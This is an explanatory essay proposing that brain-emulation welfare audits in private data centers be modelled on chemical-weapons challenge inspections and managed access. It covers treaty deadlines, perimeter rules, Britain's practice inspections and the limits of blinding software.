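# Arms-control inspections as a model for auditing the welfare of brain emulations in private data centers

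## Why would anyone inspect a private data center for the welfare of emulations?

A whole-brain emulation would be software that reproduces a particular brain's workings closely enough to behave, and perhaps feel, as that brain would. No one has emulated a human brain, and it may be impossible. Neuroscientists, economists and philosophers have written about the idea for decades, and some philosophers worry that whoever runs an emulation could do almost anything to it without anyone else finding out.

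A firm, here called the host, would probably run the brain emulations on hardware that it owns or rents in a private data center. In a welfare audit, someone independent of the host would check whether the emulations are treated as an agreed standard requires. The auditor would need access to the building, or at least to the machines, and the host would object, with some justification, that both are full of trade secrets. Chemical manufacturers and nuclear operators have the same objection to arms inspections, and the treaties that provide for those inspections contain rules for dealing with it.

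### How far the science has got

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) reserves the word "emulation" for a model that produces a brain's outputs by running the same internal causal dynamics, at some chosen level of biophysical detail. A model that only matches the outputs is a simulation, such as a language model trained on somebody's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the language model would probably make something up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The distinction matters for welfare because the usual argument that an emulation would have feelings depends on it having the brain's causal structure, which a model can lack even if it imitates someone's conversation well.

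(Similar names can mislead here. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people. By the definition above, the result would most naturally count as a simulation.)

To build an emulation, researchers would have to map a brain's wiring, record its activity and fit a working model to both. Zanichelli and colleagues collect figures that show how quickly mapping and recording get harder as brains get bigger.

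| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped at the level of synapses | Neurons recorded at once, cell by cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | All of it, in about ten datasets | About half |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | The whole brain | Roughly the top third of the brain |
| Mouse | About 70 million | 1 cubic millimeter, 0.2% of the brain | About 1 million |
| Human | About 86 billion | 1 cubic millimeter, 0.00007% of the brain | Around 100 |

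In that cubic millimeter of human tissue, software picked out some 16,000 cells, and the original release included only 104 that people had proofread.

The fly is currently the most instructive case, partly because it is disputed. In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems showed a model of a fly's brain steering a virtual body toward food, stopping to groom, and eating. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) acknowledges that a handful of neurons drive ready-made movement controllers, and that learning, plasticity and internal states such as hunger are largely missing. Yet the company had announced that it had "uploaded" a fly. Carboncopies' *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* objected to this claim and called for agreed criteria of success. Other researchers then used a network based on a worm's wiring to drive a virtual fly's body, as The Transmitter's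 *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reported. Lifelike movement is therefore poor evidence that a model of the right brain is controlling the body.

A better-controlled test came in October 2026. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) ran a fly's wiring diagram of 172,433 neurons in a simulated body, without any training. The simulated fly reached 95% of the odor sources. When they shuffled the connections but kept each neuron's number of links and whether those links excite or inhibit, it reached only 18%. The wiring therefore accounts for much of the behavior, but not all of it. Of 15 pathways with a known role in behavior, only seven passed the team's tests outright, and some of the others needed things the diagram lacks, such as an electrical synapse or ongoing background activity.

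*Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that a wiring map without molecular detail leaves out much of what determines how neurons fire. It proposes training a model to predict the missing values from detailed images of tissue. This would require images and electrical measurements of the same tissue, on a scale that does not yet exist.

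Computing power looks like the smaller obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a model with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses that ran on 14,012 graphics processors, and *CerebroSim* (2026) presents a simulator at the scale of 100 trillion synapses. But the builders of the 86-billion-neuron model estimated its connections from brain scans far too coarse to show individual synapses, so it does not reproduce any particular person's brain. It also ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time. If an emulation ran at that rate, its speed-up, the number of hours it experiences per hour of ordinary time, would be around one hundredth.

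Forecasts of when human brain emulation will arrive are imprecise. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) gives a twenty-year horizon for a functional twin of the human brain. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) write that fine-grained human emulation may be decades off, if it ever comes, but that AI could bring it closer by automating parts of the research. People also dispute whether an emulation would feel anything. If consciousness depends on the particular chemistry of neurons, software that copies only their pattern of activity might not be conscious. However, a serious chance that emulations would have feelings is enough to justify auditing.

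### What a host could do, and why it might

Anders Sandberg, co-author of the 2008 roadmap that launched the field, wrote in a 2014 paper that an emulation's software and mental states "can be erased or changed by anybody with access to the system" (quoted in Chomanski, *Sims and Vulnerability*, 2022). An emulation's survival depends on hardware it may not control, and someone could copy it illicitly without its knowledge.

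Chomanski explains what is wrong with this using the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis's account of vulnerability. One party is vulnerable to another when it needs something in order to flourish, can get it only from the other, and the other is free to withhold it. Chomanski turns this into a matter of degree. Vulnerability decreases with more independent suppliers, less vital needs, and tighter limits on the supplier's discretion. An emulation with a single host is about as vulnerable as possible on all three counts, and it stays that way for life, with an adult's mind. An audit would reduce this vulnerability by limiting the host's discretion.

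Bradley and Saad describe a hypothetical company that emulates a human-like mind called Emma, tests her by deceiving her, and erases her memory when she chooses wrongly. The company finds that for many office tasks she works best when she believes she has just woken from a nap after a nice vacation, so it keeps resetting her to productive states like this one. Short-lived copies solve pieces of a problem, report, and stop. One stage of this work takes about ten million subjective years and just under two calendar years. At that rate, if the outside world took a week to notice a wrong, it would already have involved roughly 100,000 years of experience, which is also a problem for any inspection deadline.

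A host without malice could still behave like this for economic reasons, which the economist Robin Hanson worked through in *The Age of Em* (2016). (Hanson also advises Eon Systems, according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*) If a host can copy a trained worker for the price of some hardware, that kind of labor stops being scarce, and competition pushes wages down toward the cost of running one more copy. Hanson expects many copies to exist for a single task and then end, or retire to a much slower speed.

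A host that wants to behave well faces pressure from less scrupulous competitors. Suppose hardware costs one dollar per hour of emulated experience, and a welfare standard gives emulations a third of their hours off. A host that complies pays for three hours to sell two, so each working hour costs it $1.50. A rival that ignores the standard pays $1.00. If prices are close to the cost of hardware, the first host goes out of business. The rival's work may not suffer, because the rival can give an emulation one real vacation, save the result, and restore it every morning, as Emma's owners did.

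A welfare standard is meant for the hosts that fall short of it, even if the typical emulation lives well. Hanson is fairly optimistic about the typical emulation, because emulations need never be hungry or ill, pleasant virtual surroundings cost almost nothing, and hosts would mostly copy people who like working. He may be right, but this gives no assurance about any particular host.

### Why a national law might not be enough

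A government could write a welfare standard into law and send its own inspectors, but emulations would be much easier to move than factories. A host facing strict enforcement could send its files to a data center abroad and keep selling to the same customers, who are buying finished work and may not know or care where it comes from. The strict government would lose the tax revenue and the cheap labor, and the emulations would be no better off. Each government therefore has a reason to keep a respectable law but inspect loosely.

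No one can test this prediction yet, but Chomanski points to a parallel in the US Animal Welfare Act. The Act excludes farm animals as well as rats and mice, the species that laboratories use most, and Chomanski cites scholars who find that the authorities under-enforce the protections it does contain. The parallel is imperfect because a human emulation could complain in plain English, though only through its host's machines.

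Chomanski nevertheless argues that competition between jurisdictions could protect emulations. If emulations could earn money and choose their citizenship, governments would compete to protect them in return for taxes, much as private protection firms might compete for their business. Emulations would then not have to rely on any single regulator's goodwill. Chomanski thinks such reliance would be unwise because child protection services and research ethics boards have poor or unproven records.

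The disagreement is about who chooses where an emulation runs. If hosts choose, competition favors lax governments, whereas it favors protective ones if emulations choose. Letting emulations choose is attractive but flawed, because software moves by copying. An emulation that "leaves" for a better country arrives there as a new copy, and the old one stays on the first host's hardware until somebody deletes it. The right to leave is therefore worth little unless someone can check that the host deleted the old copy, which already requires some kind of inspection. Emulations of animals could not choose a country, as Chomanski acknowledges. The proposed remedy is to let outsiders sue on their behalf and keep part of the damages, but those outsiders would need evidence.

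Outsiders could observe very little about the welfare of emulations in a private data center. Electricity use, waste heat and network traffic reveal that a data center is computing a lot, and Chomanski suggests that watching energy use might expose clandestine laboratories. But a contented emulation and a miserable one could draw the same power. A customer who talks to an emulation meets whichever copy the host presents, in whatever state the host last restored. Employees could leak information, and sometimes would. Without a leak, an outsider who wants to know how a host treats its emulations needs access to the hardware, or to records that the host can't secretly rewrite.

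### What the host would want to protect

The host's objection to such access deserves to be taken seriously, because the secrets would be real and some of them would protect the emulations too. They would include at least the following:

- The emulation software. If wiring alone doesn't fix how a brain behaves, then a firm's method for filling in the missing values could well be the most valuable thing it owns.
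- The scans. A human brain imaged at a resolution of 10 nanometers would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes), by the estimate of Zanichelli and colleagues, so a finished scan would represent an enormous investment. It is also unlike other stolen property, in that the thief could run it.
- Customer data, meaning whatever clients send in for the emulations to work on: contracts, medical files, unreleased designs. The host will often have promised to keep these confidential.
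- Security arrangements, such as floor plans, network layouts, encryption keys and guards' routines. A leak here would put everything else at risk, the emulations included.

The emulated person also has a claim to privacy, which the host has no right to waive. Reading an emulation's stored state could reveal its memories, its fears, its opinions of its employer and what it knows about its family. The person who was scanned may still be alive and have a stake in much of the same material. Sandberg, in the passage that Chomanski quotes, called for strict privacy protection, and for emulations to have legal protection or ownership of the hardware they run on, since it is in a sense their body. An auditor who copied a mind to check its welfare would commit one of the wrongs on Sandberg's list. A host with something to hide would also readily cite its emulations' privacy as a reason to keep auditors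 out.

### The precedent in arms control

Two inspection systems already work under comparable constraints. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and opens its members' chemical industries to inspection by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. A state can add an Additional Protocol to its basic inspection agreement with the IAEA, giving inspectors more information and access to more places.

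In both systems, a breach could be hidden inside a site whose owner has legitimate reasons to keep strangers out, and governments do not trust one another to inspect it. Emulations pose a similar problem, but a large difference is that arms inspectors mostly look for materials and equipment, while a welfare auditor would have to find evidence of how someone had been treated.

Using these tools for emulations is only a proposal, and it seems to have no published advocate. Neither treaty system covers emulations, and no inspectorate for them exists. Chomanski discusses protective institutions at some length, including parental licensing, child protection, ethics boards and animal welfare law, but not arms control. Chomanski's main complaint about central regulators would also apply to an international inspectorate, because the same self-interested, poorly informed people would staff it. Arms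 control has a partial answer. An inspectorate reports to many governments with opposed interests, and a government that would overlook abuses by its own hosts may be keen to expose abuses by a rival's.

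## How does a chemical weapons challenge inspection work?

Most OPCW inspections are routine visits to chemical plants that a government has declared. In a challenge inspection, any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention that suspects a violation can have the OPCW inspect any place on another member's territory, declared or not, and the accused government has no right to refuse. Challenge inspections are the part of the treaty most like a welfare audit that the host has not invited.

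Article IX of the *Chemical Weapons Convention* (OPCW) sets out the basic rights and duties. Part X of the treaty's Verification Annex gives the timetable and detailed procedures. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site reproduces Part X in *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*.

No government has ever requested a challenge inspection, so the best evidence of how one would work comes from exercises. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) describes a workshop where 28 experts from eight countries talked through an invented case. In it, the United States suspects a fictional state called D.I.R.E. of making chemical weapons at the Chamberlain Facility, a complex of about 50 buildings that D.I.R.E. has never declared. A US defense official wrote the scenario, and D.I.R.E. is uncooperative throughout, so the case is better evidence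 of what a government could get away with than of what a typical one would do.

### The request and the Council's 12 hours

The treaty encourages a government that suspects a violation to ask the other government for an explanation first, and the other government then has 10 days to reply. This step is optional, and it gives a guilty government time to remove the evidence.

A request must name the state to be inspected, the point of entry (usually an airport), the size and type of the site, and the requesting state's proposed observer. It must also describe the suspected violation, cite the relevant treaty provisions, and give "all appropriate information" behind the suspicion. The treaty sets no standard of evidence. In the fictional case, the United States has a pediatrician's account of a conversation with a chemical worker, an intercepted phone call about a shortage of ingredients, and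 infrared images of unusual activity at night. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*, a government may keep sensitive intelligence out of its request. But the inspectors will need fairly precise information to know where to look, so somebody probably has to tell them more in private.

The requesting state can leave the site's location out of its request and withhold it until the Director-General, who heads the OPCW's staff, has to tell the inspected state, at least 12 hours before the team lands. This matters because the request also goes to the Executive Council, whose 41 member governments may include the accused one.

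The Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, and may do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the treaty. Stopping it requires the votes of three quarters of all members, or 31 of the 41. The requesting and inspected states may not take part, but their seats still count toward the 41. If both sit on the Council, 31 of the other 39 members must vote to stop the inspection, so it goes ahead if at least nine of them vote against stopping it, abstain or are absent.

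This arrangement was a compromise. Some developing countries feared abuse and wanted the Council to approve each inspection, while the United States and others wanted inspections to be automatic, which is much closer to the result. The workshop's participants thought the Council was extremely unlikely to block an inspection, partly because many of its representatives worked in Brussels and the OPCW might struggle to assemble them in The Hague in time. In the fictional case, the Director-General receives the request at 7:45 on a Monday morning, the Council meets at 1 p.m., and the opponents don't have enough votes to block the inspection.

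The Director-General then turns the request into written instructions for the team, called a mandate, and picks the inspectors, none of whom may be a national of either state. A government can reject individual inspectors when the OPCW first proposes them, but it can't remove anyone from an inspection team once it has received notice of the inspection.

### The clock

Most of the deadlines run from the moment the team reaches the point of entry.

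| Step | Latest time allowed | In the fictional case |
|---|---|---|
| Inspected state learns which site | 12 hours before arrival | About 13 hours before |
| Inspected state starts recording vehicles that leave the site | 12 hours after arrival | Not specified |
| Inspected state accepts the requested perimeter or proposes another | 24 hours | 16 hours |
| Team reaches the perimeter | 36 hours | 33 hours |
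| Talks about the perimeter end | 72 hours after the team reaches the site, so 108 hours at most | 28 hours |
| Team gets access to the site | 108 hours | 108 hours |
| Inspection ends | 84 hours after access, so 192 hours at most | 192 hours |

The 24 hours for responding to the requested perimeter fall within the 36 hours for bringing the team to the site. Talks at the site can take another 72 hours, which brings the total to 108, the deadline for letting the inspectors in. The 84 hours allowed for inspection begin once they are let in. With the minimum 12 hours' notice, a government that uses all its time has 120 hours, or five days, between learning which site the inspectors want to see and opening it. The whole process then takes at most eight and a half days, not counting briefings and any extension the inspected state agrees to.

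Part X requires access "as soon as possible", with a limit of 108 hours. According to Tucker, the US Department of Defense considered the full 108 hours an absolute right, though others disputed this. A government may have legitimate reasons to use this time, such as finding out who owns the site, getting a good map and securing confidential material. In the United States, each private owner who objects can also require the government to obtain a separate warrant. D.I.R.E. agrees on the perimeter after 28 hours but keeps the inspectors outside until the 108th, without giving any such reason.

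Inspectors get into a site much faster if the government has already declared it. For most declared sites, the declaration has already fixed the perimeter, the team must arrive within 24 hours of reaching the country, and the briefing may last no more than three hours, so inspectors get in within 27 hours. According to the analysis on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, the aim was to avoid giving a declared plant more warning of a challenge inspection than of a routine one. An inspectorate for emulations could presumably save the same three days or so by having hosts register their data centers beforehand.

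### Settling the perimeter

The requesting state draws the first perimeter, which must stay at least 10 meters outside any building and must not cut through an existing security fence. If it breaks either requirement, the inspectors redraw it. Without the 10-meter requirement, a government could trace the outer walls of a laboratory and argue that access "within the perimeter" meant access to the laboratory.

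The inspected state can accept the requested perimeter or propose an alternative, which must contain all of the requested one. The alternative should also stay close to the original by meeting at least two of three conditions: its area is not much larger, the gap between the two lines is short and uniform, and part of the requested line is visible from the new one. But "should" is weaker than "shall", and according to the US analysis, a government may ultimately draw its line anywhere that encloses the whole requested perimeter. If the two sides still disagree after 72 hours at the site, the alternative perimeter becomes final.

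So an inspected state can win any dispute over the perimeter by waiting. The advantage is limited because the state must still provide access within the requested perimeter as well as its own. A larger perimeter does keep inspectors farther from sensitive buildings while they wait outside. It can also help a state that is cheating, because inspectors have more ground to search and the site has more places to hide things taken from the suspect building.

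D.I.R.E. proposes a larger perimeter that follows a highway, a railroad and a river. OPCW headquarters tells the team to accept within an hour, asking only to move the line to the river's far bank. D.I.R.E. then keeps the four-person advance team in the airport area, as the treaty also allows, until the other 26 inspectors have landed and its officials have examined all the equipment, which takes the rest of the day.

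### Watching the exits

Someone could remove evidence from the site in the meantime, so the inspected state must start recording every vehicle that leaves, by land, air or water, no later than 12 hours after the team arrives in the country. It can keep logs, take photographs or film the gates. According to the workshop's account, the OPCW did not trust this self-monitoring.

The inspectors take over when they reach the perimeter. They may identify the vehicle exits, log and film the traffic, and travel around the rest of the perimeter under escort to check for other ways out. They may also use monitoring instruments and take samples of air, soil and waste water. They must do all of this within 50 meters of the outside of the perimeter, and may continue throughout the inspection as long as they don't unreasonably hamper the site's normal work.

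Inspectors can search departing traffic, within limits that they negotiate with the inspected state, but US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site lists large exemptions in Part X. They may not search:

- anyone entering the site, or any vehicle entering it
- anyone leaving on foot or otherwise
- personal passenger vehicles that are leaving

The United States reads "personal passenger vehicles" to include privately owned cars, small trucks and recreational vehicles, but not government, military or commercial ones. Its negotiators were worried about the US Constitution's ban on unreasonable searches. They insisted that the right to inspect cover "vehicular traffic" instead of "vehicles", so that inspectors could not claim a right to search every vehicle.

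These exemptions leave a large gap. During one trial inspection at a commercial chemical plant, the shift changed and dozens of vehicles left at once. The inspectors concentrated on tankers and on large trucks carrying drums. That was sensible if they were looking for chemicals, but anyone could have driven off with a box of incriminating documents. The gap would be worse at a data center, where guarding the gates would not stop an operator from sending evidence out through a network cable or deleting it.

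### The observer

The requesting state may send one observer, who can be a national of that state or of a third state. The inspected state can refuse the observer, but the final report will record the refusal. An observer may go to the perimeter with the team, stay in contact with the requesting state's embassy, and make recommendations, which the inspectors may ignore. The inspectors must keep the observer informed of what they find. Inside the perimeter, the observer sees only what the inspected state allows.

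The restriction is understandable, because an observer works for a rival government and does not share the inspectors' duty to protect confidential information. In one British exercise, the person playing the observer arrived with a list of intelligence to gather. The inspected side responded by confining the observer to a small room for the whole inspection, and the observer called a press conference to accuse the inspected side of hiding something. The workshop advised showing observers enough to confirm that the inspectors had been thorough.

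### Inside the site

Before entering the site, the inspectors receive a briefing and a map, and they draw up a plan of what they want to see. The inspected state can point out areas it considers sensitive and irrelevant to the inspection. The inspectors and the state then negotiate how much the inspectors will see, as well as their use of interviews, photographs, records and samples, under limits known as managed access.

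Part X also limits the inspectors directly. They must use the least intrusive effective method, starting with the mildest procedures they find acceptable and moving to more intrusive ones only as they consider necessary. The inspected state can still decline to agree to a method. Inspectors may not seek or record information that clearly has nothing to do with the suspected violation, and they must not keep material that turns out to be irrelevant.

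Eighty-four hours is a short time to inspect a large site. The workshop expected the team to work around the clock, with each inspector doing eight hours of active inspection a day. Setting up the laboratory would take four to six hours, and the OPCW's staff thought a team could realistically collect and analyze five to seven samples. Auditors would go through production logs, overtime sheets and invoices. The OPCW did not recruit experts in forensic computing, so inspectors would examine hard disks only as far as their own skills allowed. An inspectorate for data centers would need very different staff.

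D.I.R.E. further limits what the inspectors can do in the time they have. On the second day they discover that it has sent every worker home except the manager, supposedly to make their job easier, and nobody can find some of the keys. On the third day they may enter only five of the research laboratory's 15 rooms, chosen at random by number, and all five are empty. On the way out the team leader notices what looks like a high-security area and asks unsuccessfully to see it. On the last day D.I.R.E. refuses to let them sample some drums of what seems to be chemical waste. It offers treated waste water instead, on condition that software hides part of the analysis. The samples contain none of the chemicals that the treaty controls most strictly.

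The inspectors have had some access to every structure and have proved nothing. The workshop considered such an outcome normal. A violator would almost certainly not let inspectors into a building full of chemical munitions, because refusing to cooperate would do it less political damage than being caught with them. It would also have had days to move what it could. A "smoking gun" is therefore unlikely. According to Tucker, inspectors can realistically expect at most a "whiff of cordite", a set of anomalies that would be hard to explain if the site were innocent. Failing to find proof does not show that the site is innocent.

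### The report and the judgment

If the physical evidence is likely to be ambiguous, the inspected state's behavior is also important evidence. The inspectors must therefore report the facts they found, how much access and cooperation they received, and how far this allowed them to carry out their mandate. They would report a locked corridor, for example, even if nobody ever learned what was behind it.

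The team submits a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to its normal place of work, and the Director-General sends it to both states and the Council. The inspected state receives a draft of the final report within 20 days of the end of the inspection. It can ask the OPCW to keep confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons internal, and propose changes, which OPCW staff may accept or reject. The final report is due within 30 days of the end of the inspection and goes to every member state. More detailed evidence stays at the OPCW in a protected appendix.

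The Executive Council, not the inspectors, considers whether anyone has broken the treaty. It reviews the inspectors' report and must "address any concerns" about whether a violation occurred, whether the request was within the treaty's scope, and whether the requesting state abused its right to ask. The wording is deliberately vague because some developing countries wanted an international body to rule on violations, while the United States and others wanted each government to judge for itself. On the US reading, the Council can discuss a violation and call for remedies but cannot formally find that one has happened.

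The Council can still ask a state to correct the problem, or make recommendations to the Conference, the assembly of all member states. The Conference can suspend a member's rights under the treaty, recommend collective measures, and take grave cases to the United Nations. Every step after the inspectors' report therefore depends on whether governments are willing to act.

The requesting state also faces some risk. At the end of the fictional case, D.I.R.E.'s deputy foreign minister calls the inspection frivolous and abusive, and demands that the United States pay D.I.R.E.'s expenses and lost profits, plus punitive damages. Article IX provides only that if the Council concludes that the requesting state abused the procedure, it must consider whether that state should pay some of the cost.

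## What may an inspected site withhold under managed access?

An inspected state must let inspectors in, but it may cover or lock away items unrelated to chemical weapons, as long as it makes a real effort to show in some other way that they are unrelated. Kohen, Rivers and Gilbert, in *Managed Access*, credit the Chemical Weapons Convention with bringing the term "managed access" into arms control. Wallace (2011), in *Introduction to Managed Access*, traces the older practice to European confidence-building measures of the 1980s.

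### The bargain in Part X

The text of Part X on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site requires the inspected state to allow "the greatest degree of access", taking into account its constitutional rules on property and searches. But the state may do what is necessary to protect national security, and it may keep confidential any information "not related to chemical weapons", which would include most trade secrets.

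Managed-access rights belong to the government, not the site's owner. A firm with a secret process must therefore rely on its own country's officials to protect the secret, and they may care more about finishing the inspection quickly. A company hosting emulations would be in the same position under a treaty with the same rule.

A state that gives less than full access to a place, an activity or a piece of information must make "every reasonable effort" to clear up the suspicion by other means, but it isn't required to succeed. The same duty applies to each object, building, container or vehicle that it has shielded from the inspectors. The state might lift part of a cover, if it chooses to, or let the inspectors look into a room from the doorway.

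Nobody at the site has the authority to decide whether a secret is unrelated to chemical weapons. Suppose a state says that a locked room contains a new pesticide process when it contains a nerve agent production line. The state is breaking the treaty, which forbids using these protections to conceal a violation, but the inspectors can't establish this without the access they were denied.

Part X is also slightly ambiguous about who makes the final decision. It gives the state a "right" to take protective measures but leaves the extent of access to negotiation. According to Tucker, the experts at the 2002 workshop took this to mean that a state can use a managed-access technique only if the inspectors agree. In practice, the inspectors can't force their way in. If they reject a restriction and the state won't compromise, they can ask for better evidence and record the disagreement in their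 report.

Inspectors and hosts have less to negotiate at a declared plant that already has a facility agreement, a standing document on how the OPCW inspects it. Inspectors get unimpeded access within the boundaries of that agreement and negotiate only for access beyond them. This seems worth copying for data centers, since a host and an inspectorate could negotiate most of the limits before anyone made an accusation.

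### The seven measures

Paragraph 48 of Part X lists seven protective measures as examples, so a state may propose others. The treaty does not specify what each measure leaves visible, so the right-hand column below is an interpretation.

| Measure | What it hides | What inspectors can still see |
|---|---|---|
| Removing sensitive papers from offices | The contents of those papers | The offices, and any records the state agrees to show |
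| Shrouding displays, stores and equipment | Markings, shapes and design details | That something is there, where it is and roughly how big it is |
| Shrouding computers and electronic systems | Screens, models and connections | Roughly how much equipment there is |
| Logging off computers and turning off data displays | Files and live readings | The machines, and the plant around them |
| Limiting sample analysis to the presence or absence of listed chemicals or their breakdown products | Everything else in the sample, such as an unlisted commercial ingredient | Whether the listed chemicals are there |
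| Random selective access: inspectors choose a set number or percentage of buildings, or of the rooms and contents inside one | Everything they don't choose, and the overall picture | Whatever they do choose, though parts of it may be under shrouds |
| Admitting only individual inspectors to certain areas, in exceptional cases | The area, from the rest of the team | The area, as one or a few people see it |

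Shrouding costs the inspectors little when the thing they are looking for is large. A cloth over a control panel can't conceal a row of artillery shells. Documents have no such minimum size, and taking papers out of offices could deprive the inspectors of exactly the logs and invoices that they would want to audit. The duty to offer alternative means covers information as well as places, so the state still owes them some substitute. (At a data center, the two measures for computers could hide most of what a welfare auditor had come to see.)

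The last measure in the table is probably the most useful one for a chemical company, whose most sensitive areas tend to be the research laboratories and pilot plants where it tries out new processes on a small scale. Tucker gives the example of a team that waits at the door of a pilot plant while one member walks through and checks that it contains no prohibited weapons or activities. Only one inspector sees the firm's process instead of a dozen, but the whole team then depends on what that person notices. A munitions specialist may well miss something that a chemical engineer would find odd.

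### Britain's practice inspections

Much of this comes from the British government's experiments on its own sites. Britain had an interest in making challenge inspections work. The version under negotiation in Geneva drew largely on Britain's 1986 proposal, according to *Disarmament Policy*, a minister's answer in Hansard, the official record of Parliament. Britain presented its first paper on trial inspections at military sites in June 1989 and believed that no other country had yet tried anything similar (Hansard, 1989).

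The full program consisted of six practice challenge inspections over two years, all at government-owned sites. According to Hansard (1990), the main purpose was to test whether Britain could demonstrate compliance while protecting national security, particularly at sensitive sites. In July 1990, the government presented the results to the Geneva negotiators in a 25-page analysis, *Verification of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (United Kingdom, 1990).

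*Inspections on Request* (Cooper 1990) describes the inspections from the point of view of a technical adviser to the British delegation. The early ones went badly. The receiving side granted access little by little, and the inspectors grew frustrated at having to argue for every building, especially when one they had argued for turned out to be empty. An empty building usually made them more suspicious and demanding rather than reassuring them. The British devised random selective access to break this cycle.

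One trial of managed access took place at a Royal Air Force station that stored nuclear weapons. The inspectors could see a number of bunkers inside an obviously secure area, and the hosts told them to pick any 20% to enter. Some of the bunkers they picked contained nuclear weapons. The inspectors waited outside while staff masked the sensitive features, and anyone from the site who went in or out had to be checked to make sure they weren't carrying anything away.

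Cooper thought that this gave the inspectors the initiative, since they decided where to go, while preventing them from working out how many weapons the station held. He also thought that, because nobody could have predicted their choice, it effectively showed them that none of the bunkers contained chemical weapons. That last claim is too strong. If a single bunker had held chemical shells, inspectors who opened one bunker in five would have had a four-in-five chance of missing it. An unpredictable choice makes hiding weapons riskier, particularly for a state that wants to hide many, but it doesn't prove that the unopened bunkers contain none.

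The other site, which designed, developed and produced components for nuclear weapons, was harder, and one building there was especially sensitive. The receiving side divided this building into about forty zones, which did not always follow its internal walls, and offered the inspectors access to up to 20% of them, or about eight. Inside the zones, staff shrouded only objects and areas that they considered too small to contain anything relevant to the Convention. They divided some very sensitive zones again and offered a choice of sub-zones. According to Cooper, even an inspector who was a nuclear scientist could not work out what the building was for or how much material it handled.

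These offers depended on a lot of preparation. Cooper recommends that a government decide before any inspection on the "irreducible minimum" it must hide, whether that is part of a missile, an aircraft or a room. Its opening offer can be more restrictive, and may be enough. If it isn't, officials can give ground in steps until they reach that limit. Staff who don't know the limit tend to refuse everything, which is how the early trials went wrong.

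Cooper also argues that cooperation serves the site's own interests, because inspectors who get sensible answers leave sooner and are likely to learn less by accident. John Walker of the British Foreign Office, who presented the lessons of Britain's trials to the 2002 workshop, partly agreed. He advised sites to be as open as possible wherever they had no specific security concern, and to look up answers they didn't know instead of guessing. But when staff seemed too helpful, the inspectors suspected that someone was steering them.

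Walker's boldest lesson is that a government can provide some form of access to any building, however sensitive. This is encouraging for data center inspections, because the British had tried their methods in places with secrets at least as serious as a company's source code. But safe access doesn't guarantee that inspectors will see anything useful. The stated aims of the six trials were to test whether an innocent site could demonstrate its innocence without giving away secrets, and did not include catching a guilty one. The evidence that the trials succeeded also comes largely from the government that ran them and was promoting managed access.

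The secrets at these sites were also mostly military. A commercial secret could be harder to protect, since a competitor might profit from a detail as small as the choice of a catalyst, and a firm has less practice than an air force at keeping visitors away from what it wants to hide. Britain went on to hold practice challenge inspections in private industry. CBW Events' *United Kingdom and the Chemical Weapons Convention negotiations* lists a British paper from June 1991 on such inspections at civil chemical plants, and a report from that February on two inspections that Britain held jointly with Germany.

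Other governments had meanwhile started their own trials. The Conference on Disarmament (1990) lists reports from the Soviet Union, both German states, the Netherlands, Czechoslovakia and France, covering chemical plants as well as military sites. According to a chronology published alongside Cooper's article, the French chose an army ammunition depot that they called "not particularly sensitive". This was a much easier test than Britain's trials at nuclear sites. Britain kept practicing after the Convention took effect, and Hansard (1999) mentions an exercise at a defense site that included people from the OPCW and other countries.

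The trials seem to have influenced the treaty. Cooper's list of useful techniques includes shrouding, locking papers in safes, logging off computers and turning off "data-indicating devices", and paragraph 48 repeats much of it almost word for word. The trials could instead have borrowed from the treaty, since negotiators were already circulating drafts, but by Cooper's account the British invented at least random selective access. Paragraph 48 leaves out two items on Cooper's list: instruments for examining sealed munitions, and careful control of what staff say to inspectors.

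### How protection can defeat the inspection

By 2002 people had enough experience of managed access to criticize it. Participants in the workshop whose proceedings Tucker edited objected to its reputation as a cure-all for the conflict between secrecy and inspection. They pointed out that only the inspected side asks for it and that it offers inspectors few benefits, if any. Inspectors naturally become suspicious when a state proposes more of it than the situation seems to need.

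This complaint is a little unfair. Inspectors may learn less from a partly shrouded building than from an open one, but at Britain's nuclear weapons site the realistic alternative was a locked building. Inspectors can also propose their own techniques when the two sides are stuck. But the complaint is right about incentives. Each restriction protects the site while the inspectors lose evidence, so a state has an incentive to ask for more restrictions than it needs. Blinding and random selective access show how this can weaken an inspection.

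Blinding means using software to hide part of an instrument's reading. The main instrument in the inspectors' portable laboratory separates a sample into its ingredients and breaks each ingredient into fragments. It then compares the pattern of fragments, called a spectrum, with a library of known chemicals. An unrestricted reading could reveal a company's ingredients. The OPCW therefore requires blinding software with five levels, and inspectors must negotiate with the inspected state which level to use.

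At the fifth and strictest level, the software reports only whether the sample contains a Schedule 1 chemical, meaning one on the treaty's most tightly controlled list, without naming it. The chemist can't tell whether the spectrum matched the library exactly or only in part, or even whether the machine is working properly. Testing the machine on a known sample beforehand would presumably show whether it works, but a "yes" would still be hard to interpret. If a harmless compound resembled a nerve agent closely enough to produce a partial match, an innocent firm might have to give up the blinding to clear its name.

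A negative result can also mislead, because the software does not report chemicals that are missing from the treaty's lists. A state that had developed a new nerve agent could pass the test with a sample containing it. Inspectors who suspected this would have to send the sample to an outside laboratory. They also can't easily change a machine's level of blinding once they have set it, so they need a second machine to examine a puzzling result more closely.

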